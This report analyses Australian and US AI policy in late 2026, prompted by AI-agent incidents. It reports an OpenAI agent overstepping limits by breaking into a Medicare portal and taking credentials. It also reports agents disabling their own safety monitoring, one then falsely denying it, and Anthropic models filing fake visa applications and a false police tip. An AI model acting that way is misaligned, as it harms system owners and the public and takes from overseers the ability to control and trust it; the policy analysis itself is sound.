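Australia was responding to a real intrusion, whereas governments that reacted to Mythos were preparing for attacks that had not yet happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government in September. In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator with the power to penalise companies. The government intends to put the legislation to Parliament in 2027, so AI developers have no new duties yet.

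### What the agent did

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics, including how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the model had difficulty finding this figure and took actions OpenAI had not authorised.

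Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. It found that, without an account or password, it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page.

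OpenAI later identified activity on four government systems:

| System | What OpenAI's models did | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal (Services Australia) | Got non-public access, ran commands and wrote files | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |
| Crime-mapping tool (New South Wales) | Sent requests using credentials that the tool supplies to browsers | Settings, job logs and website metadata |
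| Health reporting system (Victoria) | Used an exposed access key | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics; tried and failed to bypass access controls | Data that appears to have been public already |

On this account, only the Medicare case was clearly a break-in. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had read anyone's medical records, and Albanese said no personal details had been taken. The Associated Press reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026) that the information from the Medicare portal has since become public.

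### Why the government learned of it in September

In July, after a separate incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI began checking its earlier training and testing for similar behaviour. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after OpenAI's staff learned of it.

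The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it during a daily check almost 36 hours later. They treated it as a report of a possible software flaw and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. The government therefore added to the delay, but OpenAI caused most of it.

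The email was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement less than three weeks later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime. Even so, the email gave Services Australia less reason to act urgently than the facts justified, because stolen credentials can let an intruder return.

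Albanese revealed the breach on 23 September in a speech to the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he had already complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. The government ordered a rapid review. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. The company promised money for cyber defences and a local task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). It also tightened network restrictions on its research models and expanded its monitoring of them.

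Albanese then softened his tone towards OpenAI. He called the company constructive and open in its dealings since the disclosure, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee.

### Australian policy before the breach

The government had once proposed mandatory guardrails, or binding safety rules, for AI. In July 2025 an official health review, TGA's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), still suggested that these could fill gaps in existing law. But the safety chapter of the December 2025 National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, made established laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and left each regulator responsible for its own field. A new AI Safety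 Institute would monitor and test AI and advise ministers and regulators. The press saw this as a retreat, for example in Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*.

Critics thought the plan was too thin. *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, March 2026) described the plan's safety policy as little more than a single bullet point and noted that the government had scrapped its own proposal for an expert advisory body. An opinion piece in Cyber Daily said the plan might follow the pattern of Australian cybersecurity policy, in which governments tightened the law only after major breaches.

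Australia's AI policy had begun to change before ministers knew of the Medicare breach. On 15 July 2026 Albanese announced an end to the case-by-case approach and a new AI office in his own department, according to *'Just more bureaucracy'* (FBC News, 2026). He also promised national standards for AI. Early coverage focused on other subjects. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) emphasised artists and data centres, while *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (SBS News, 2026) listed copyright, education, the workforce and energy. By September the government was preparing AI laws to start in 2027, and it had been hardening its rhetoric before the breach became public, according to *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026).

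July 2026 is therefore a fairer baseline than December 2025 for judging the breach's effect. Legislation was already on its way by July, and the breach added frontier-model safety to it. A comparison with December makes it seem that the breach turned a government with little interest in new AI rules into one planning a regulator.

### What is announced, proposed and in force

On 10 November Albanese and three other ministers accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review and set out plans for the 2027 legislation. The penalties would apply to companies that break the safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

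| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulator able to impose financial penalties | Announced, without details of the penalties |
| Duty to notify the government of incidents rapidly | Announced for the 2027 legislation |
| Duties to secure models, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation | Announced for the 2027 legislation |
| Legal protection for companies that report incidents or near misses | Officials to explore options |
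| Criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules | Officials to consider options |
| Offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | Officials to consider options |
| Any new legal duty on AI developers | None in force |

Ministers promised more than the review recommended. Its third recommendation was that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so accepting it committed the government only to considering the idea. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations created no reporting rule and set no start date. Albanese made the firmer promises in his announcement, and they still depend on a bill.

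Albanese called Australia a "first mover". It may be the first country to plan such a regulator after an AI agent broke into a government system, but California and the EU already had laws covering frontier developers.

Australian ministers openly attributed their policy changes to the breach, while American officials seldom attributed theirs to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Albanese's own department, PM&C, opens by identifying the incident as its trigger. The breach is a convincing explanation for the review and the sudden emphasis on incident reporting, but a much weaker one for the decision to legislate on AI at all. It is too early to judge how long the change will last, because Parliament has not yet passed the legislation.

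### The breach or the delay?

Albanese at first complained mainly that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). In November he called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor". The reviewers similarly judged the timing and method of disclosure inadequate, and considered the immediate damage less important than the lack of preparation the incident had exposed.

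If OpenAI had reported the intrusion within days, it might have remained a technical matter between two security teams. Services Australia's staff initially treated it as one. The reviewers found that officials did not consider the incident's wider implications early because they were unsure how novel it was. OpenAI's long silence gave Albanese a complaint that any voter could understand.

The delay in reporting explains only part of the government's response. Most of the planned duties concern the safety of models, and the possible new offence would punish a company for failing to prevent harm even if it reported the harm promptly. This was also the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, which would have alarmed ministers whenever they heard of it. The breach was probably a stronger reason than the delay for rules that go beyond reporting, though the delay probably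 contributed more to the political scandal.

The intrusion happened in June, but in Birkland's terms the focusing event was its disclosure in September. Albanese's office learned of the breach only a few days before the public did, and the tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce it before the government was ready. Ministers had far less time to decide how to interpret the breach than American officials had with Mythos.

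### Reporting that depends on goodwill

Breach-reporting laws usually put the duty to report on the victim, because ordinary hackers have good reason to keep quiet. In this case the victim, Services Australia, apparently noticed nothing for almost three months, and OpenAI, whose model had broken in, held the evidence. OpenAI deserves some credit for looking through old records and volunteering what it found. But it chose when to write, whom to tell and how to describe the incident, and Services Australia could not check for omissions until it investigated.

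A disclosure deadline would have solved only part of the problem. New Australian laws require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. OpenAI's staff had certainly recorded the incident by 12 August, so if a similar rule had applied to the company from that date, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But up to 54 days had already passed before OpenAI recorded the intrusion, and a deadline that starts at discovery cannot make a company discover an intrusion sooner. Earlier discovery would require better monitoring during training, which the proposed duty to maintain security controls might cover.

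The threat of prosecution could also discourage developers from searching billions of old runs for crimes by their own models. The reviewers try to address this in their fourth recommendation, which is to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how agencies may use what firms tell them about cyberattacks. Their eighth recommendation, on criminal law, could discourage such disclosure. The two are compatible if the law protects prompt reporting but still punishes reckless development or concealment, though the legislation will have to specify which conduct is protected and which is punished.

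### Objections to the plan

Many of the published objections are that the plan may be too weak or hard to carry out. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing and how the public would know they were competent. Officials said the AI Safety Institute would assess models, but that does not settle where its experts will come from. The reviewers suggested staff exchanges with AI companies, which might supply some of the skills but could also leave the government dependent on the firms it is regulating.

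Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubts that fines can work on companies this rich and wants their leaders to be criminally liable, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). His university has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, addressed part of Walsh's concern by saying that nobody should be able to plead that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Hacking offences commonly depend on intent, and OpenAI says it intended no intrusion. A failure-to-prevent offence would instead depend on whether the company had taken reasonable steps. As described, however, it applies to the company, so it might not cover the executives Walsh wants to hold liable.

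It is still unclear whether the June breach violated any Australian law. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the planned laws would have covered it. This leaves a significant gap in the case for the laws, which ministers are presenting as a response to the breach.

Others blamed the government's own defences. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) says the breach exposed several gaps in them. The defence minister, Richard Marles, replied that the review showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". The reviewers found the procedures for malicious attacks well designed but unsuited to an incident like this one. They also urged agencies to replace old technology and put fewer systems on the open internet. The review was not fully independent, because Services Australia took part in it.

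The opposition had dismissed the July plan for an AI office as more bureaucracy. American retaliation may be a greater practical risk, because the Trump administration already objects to Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 and its levies on platforms that carry news. Henry Fraser, the technology lawyer who had criticised the December plan, thought the government had either discounted a backlash or decided that domestic concern about AI mattered more.

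British ministers feared that they would lose access to American models if they passed their own testing law. Australia's position is somewhat stronger because AI companies also want to build data centres there. OpenAI is a partner in a planned 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney, and Anthropic has a local partner for a planned 2.16-gigawatt data centre in Queensland. Both projects were still waiting for government approval in late September.

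## US policy from August to December 2026

The change in US policy that began in the spring lasted into December in a weaker and less visible form. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework that President Trump had ordered in June but did not publish it. They also set up a task force on AI, told companies to report incidents, and reportedly asked two of them to pause some research. Trump's statements changed far more than the rules, and no new federal regulation or statute appears to have required developers to take part in testing, report incidents or pause research.

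### The unpublished testing framework

The June order gave officials until the beginning of August to design a framework through which developers could show the government their most capable hacking models early. They met the deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details, and the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September.

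*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported a few of the framework's terms. The government gets a 30-day preview of frontier models. Officials have classified the tests and the thresholds that determine which models count as frontier models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but the White House would not say who had seen the final version or when companies would start using it.

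The framework is not classified, so the need to keep the tests secret does not explain why the rest was not made public. Because the procedure is unpublished, outsiders still cannot tell when the 30 days begin for a developer that releases a model straight to the public, or how officials and developers choose the "trusted partners" who get a model next. They also cannot check whether officials treat all developers alike. Unequal treatment was a common complaint when the government forced Anthropic's models offline and left OpenAI's alone.

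The government does not appear to have published a list of participating companies or tested models. The three companies that reviewed the draft are the most likely participants, though reviewing it did not commit them to anything. They had a commercial reason to cooperate, since a voluntary scheme is harder to refuse when the government running it is a major customer. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts flowing, while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

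The framework is the most direct product of the spring alarm, and its completion on time is good evidence that the administration was still interested in August. But the published record gives little indication of how many new frontier models have gone through the full 30 days since then.

### CAISI becomes CAISSI

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, lost two directors in 2026 just as demand for its work rose. The department hired the first in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). CAISI therefore had no permanent director when officials completed the framework, or in November, when the head of its parent institute was also its acting director.

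On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that "Super Intelligence" became the government's preferred term in official documents and communications. CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently because of this order. There is no sign that the new name changed its powers.

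A change in whom the staff answer to would matter more. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently become involved in supervising the centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a version of the AP story, says CAISSI's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office that it does not identify. The claim comes from two anonymous former government officials. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the same story, so it is not separate confirmation. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

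Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and OpenAI had already urged policymakers to increase its funding. Both views are plausible, but the arrangement is informal and only a few weeks old, so it is too early to tell which is right.

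The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department had told Congress that the June directive against Anthropic was based on an official evaluation, and such evaluations were CAISI's job. If the people who test a model report to the officials who want to restrict it, and the results are not published, the developer and Congress cannot tell whether the tests justified the restriction.

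### What Trump said, and what changed

Trump's statements about AI risk varied between September and November 2026. The quotations in the table are from 14 September (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*), early November (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*) and 19 November (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

| Date in 2026 | What Trump said or did | New legal duty for AI developers |
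|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | None |
| 29 September | Promised never to "stifle" AI, and signed a voluntary accord with AI companies | None |
| 4 October | Announced a Super Intelligence Force | None |
| Early November | "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the United States far behind China | None |
| 19 November | Told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation" | None |

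These positions are less contradictory than they sound. The "hoax" referred to human extinction, while the June order dealt with hacking, and a president can dismiss one danger while preparing for the other. "Guardrails" can also be voluntary, so Trump could accept them and oppose strict regulation in the same month. His statements are still a poor guide to policy. They suggested that the testing framework would disappear in September and that new rules would arrive in November, but neither seems to have happened.

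Vice President JD Vance had warned technology executives about the new models in April. On 29 September he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The emphasis had moved back towards the hands-off position of 2025, though Vance's praise was compatible with his earlier warning, since the June order was voluntary too.

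The task force may change more than tone. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its co-chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the government's personnel office and a Pentagon undersecretary. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he had not explained its powers or outlined any specific actions.

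The task force's leadership continues a shift toward intelligence agencies, which began when the June order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a deciding role. By October the country's top intelligence official was leading AI policy as a whole, and the Commerce Department, home of CAISSI, had none of the four leading posts. Baumgartner and Jones's theory suggests that such an arrangement may outlast the alarm that created it, but the task force has no stated powers and could also achieve nothing.

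### The accord of 29 September

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The administration's most visible response was an accord that Trump signed with tech executives. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) names six of them: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the White House lunch that day but are not on NPR's list.

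The companies agreed to introduce "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls worked, and set up a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. They would also try to make sure that their tools did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The article does not mention sending the audit reports to the government. The companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of these things.

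Trump called the accord "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also said that a board of about ten people would oversee the arrangement. The Super Intelligence Force followed five days later, but it is unclear whether it replaced the board. In November the administration still had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

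One sentence in the accord said that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Biden's officials had made a firmer promise in September 2023, when they called that year's commitments a bridge to government action and announced an executive order, which Biden signed at the end of October. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking disclosures. A colleague, Shri Narayanan, thought that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. Amodei said after signing that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

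The agents' behaviour clearly contributed to the meeting, but it was not the only reason. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September had found that 73 percent of respondents worried AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow development. Data centres were also unpopular, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. At the same event, Trump promised that technology companies would make "massive contributions" to the communities where they built.

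In April, officials had acted before most of the public had heard of Mythos. By September the public was worried, and Trump, who wanted to protect both the industry and his party, had good reason to be seen extracting promises from AI companies. The industry was also divided. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Amodei had called for leading firms to slow down, and that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted safety measures to catch up, while Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the danger. Both camps could sign the accord because it did not call for a slowdown.

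### A duty to report, without a law

The government came closest to a new rule on 9 October, when Anthropic told the Super Intelligence Force about several incidents it had discovered in late September. In the best documented one, an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications during testing through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had contacted the department on 8 October. The department processed none of the applications, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

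The task force's leaders responded within hours. In a statement obtained by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*), they said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that doing so was "not optional". Curi and colleagues described the administration's earlier approach as "voluntary at least in name". Other outlets also used the word "mandate", as in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

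The statement probably did not create a legal duty. A federal agency normally needs a statute, a regulation or a contract to compel a private company to hand over information, and the task force cited none. The statement set no deadline beyond "immediately", did not define an incident and named no penalty. It did refer to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading laboratories, presumably the accord that Trump and the executives had signed ten days earlier. But press accounts of the accord do not mention a promise to report incidents, and Trump had called it voluntary. Officials had also treated a voluntary measure as binding in June, when they accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" an order that only invited cooperation.

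Companies might comply anyway, because they had seen what happened to Fable 5 in June and most large developers want federal contracts. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chair helps lead the task force, can also act against companies that deceive consumers. These pressures are real but depend on how officials feel about a particular company. California's reporting law is narrower, and fake visa applications might not count as "critical safety incidents" under it, but it specifies what developers must report and by when.

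Officials openly tied this action to an event, which they rarely did with the withholding of Mythos. The task force said that the disclosure "underscores precisely why" Trump had created it. The event can explain the demand for reports but not the creation of the task force, which was already five days old. Australia, responding to the Medicare breach, promised a similar reporting duty but accepted that it needed legislation first, whereas American officials announced theirs immediately, with no apparent legal basis.

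OpenAI continued to publish incidents after the demand. By 16 October it had disclosed 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. Neither disclosure appears to have led to a new federal measure, or even a public statement like the one of 9 October. As far as is known, those cases did not involve American government systems, which may explain the different response.

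### More models held back

Two developers later showed restraint too. If Anthropic's restraint had been what led the government to act in April, theirs should have led it to act again.

On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

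The government does not appear to have responded specifically to GPT-6.1. The companies signed the accord the next day, but the hacking incidents, the election and the opposition to data centres are enough to explain that meeting. At the event, Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He does not seem to have been referring to GPT-6.1, but shelving a model fits his claim that the industry polices itself. When a company voluntarily withholds a dangerous product, officials can conclude either that the danger is real or that they do not need to regulate it.

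The GPT-6.1 case also lacked much of what had made Mythos urgent. Agencies wanted to use Mythos's hacking skills, and officials could argue about who should get access next. OpenAI was worried about how GPT-6.1 itself behaved and did not release it to selected customers, so officials had no list of users to dispute. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

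Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to speed up its own research.

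No federal response was apparent by 5 December. Five days is too short to judge the government's reaction, although in April officials summoned bank executives on the day Mythos was announced. The delay may have little practical effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

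Both cases fit the view that officials reacted in the spring mainly to what Mythos could do, and less to Anthropic's decision to withhold it. With GPT-6.1 and the training delay, the companies also sent a credible signal by giving up time or sales, but neither case involved a new capability that threatened banks or government systems. The comparison is imperfect because by autumn officials already had a framework and a task force and may have felt less need to act.

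### The NSA and cryptography

Early in December, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

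OpenAI and Anthropic published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. These measures addressed part of the concern, but the companies did not announce a pause, which left them free to continue the research.

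These events closely resemble those of the spring. Companies discovered a dangerous capability and warned officials privately, and a security agency asked for restrictions before most of the public knew there was a problem. As in April, when the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to add users, the reports mention a request but no legal order. This time, the request concerned research findings, which may be harder to contain than a model on a company's own servers because another team can discover the same mathematics.

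The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made that argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The NSA's position is easier to defend for a short pause, which could give engineers time to replace vulnerable systems before attackers learn how to break them. Such a pause needs an end date and a plan for repairs, and neither appears in the reports.

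### Congress before and after the midterms

None of the main proposals to regulate frontier models had become law by 5 December. They ranged from a ban on some kinds of AI to a bill that a developer had drafted.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would ban AI that far exceeds human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill would apply to systems that already exist. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Sanders kept pressing for the full ban, and in early December he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according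 to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential draft of an AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators who test models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

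The criticism about evaluators is hard to answer, because Amodei had called in June for mandatory testing by a "qualified" third party, and a licence is an obvious way to decide who is qualified. The court requirement is easier to understand after the Fable 5 affair, because the Commerce Department never published its evidence and a judge would have forced officials to produce it. But a standard of imminent catastrophe could protect a very dangerous model that fell short of it, and a court might take weeks to rule on a model that the public was already using.

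Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to put AI at the top of its agenda, hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Well before any statute passes, committees could use these powers to demand the August framework, CAISSI's unpublished reports and the evaluation behind the June directive, all of which the administration has so far withheld.

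Legislation is less certain. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI laws had become much more likely. It said the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring safety rules had done well, although AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Since December 2025, Trump has wanted a national standard that displaces most state AI laws, so one conceivable bargain would combine federal safety duties with limits on state laws. Safety advocates would give up state laws already in force in return for federal ones that Congress has not yet written.

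## How long voluntary commitments last

Most of what the US government was asking of frontier developers in December 2026 was voluntary. How long a voluntary commitment lasts depends partly on who can end it, which differs for published promises, acts of restraint and government programmes.

A company can rewrite a promise it has published, usually with the approval of its own board, but doing so loses it trust among staff, customers and officials. Keeping the promise is easy until it forbids something the company wants to do.

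Anthropic gave up sales every day that it withheld Mythos Preview. It could end the restriction and start making those sales without changing any document.

Either side can end a voluntary government programme, such as the testing framework that officials finished in August. A developer can stop taking part, though it risks offending a government that is also a large customer. A president can cancel the programme by signing an order, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rule.

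### Grades for the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded the fifteen companies that made the 2023 commitments and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the requirement.

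Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest in discussion with colleagues. Two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, so scoring the vaguely worded promises required a lot of judgement.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45.

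Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. A company that scored zero may have had good defences but not disclosed them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so a company can evidently disclose something about its security without helping thieves.

The highest average, 92 percent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images. That figure is inflated because companies that made no models for generating sound or images passed automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 percent.

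Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Companies seem to have kept the promises that suited their business, although Wang and colleagues could not tell which practices would have existed without the commitments.

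The 53 percent is not a compliance rate, because the scores depended partly on what companies published and how generously they were marked. Companies lost points when they published no evidence, although only their promise to report on their models required them to publish any. Generous marking also raised the scores. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

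At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies made further commitments, mainly to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. A developer can rewrite its own framework, so the number of companies that have published one reveals little about how firmly the frameworks bind them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows how much a framework can change.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

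In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) set out a series of safety levels, with stricter standards for guarding model weights and preventing misuse as its models became more dangerous. If its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, it would stop training more capable models or delay their release. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

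Anthropic called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What it would do if rivals were less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever safeguards fell behind capability | Loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state's reckless project |
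| 2.0, October 2024 | When a model in training matched or exceeded one that needed stronger security than Anthropic had | Possibly lower its own required safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | In two scenarios, both involving "highly capable" models | Make no general promise to delay |

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in October 2024, kept a firm rule on pausing but added a footnote about competitors. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to act. In 2023, Anthropic had written that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous too.

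Smaller changes also made the policy easier to meet. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard. It said the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

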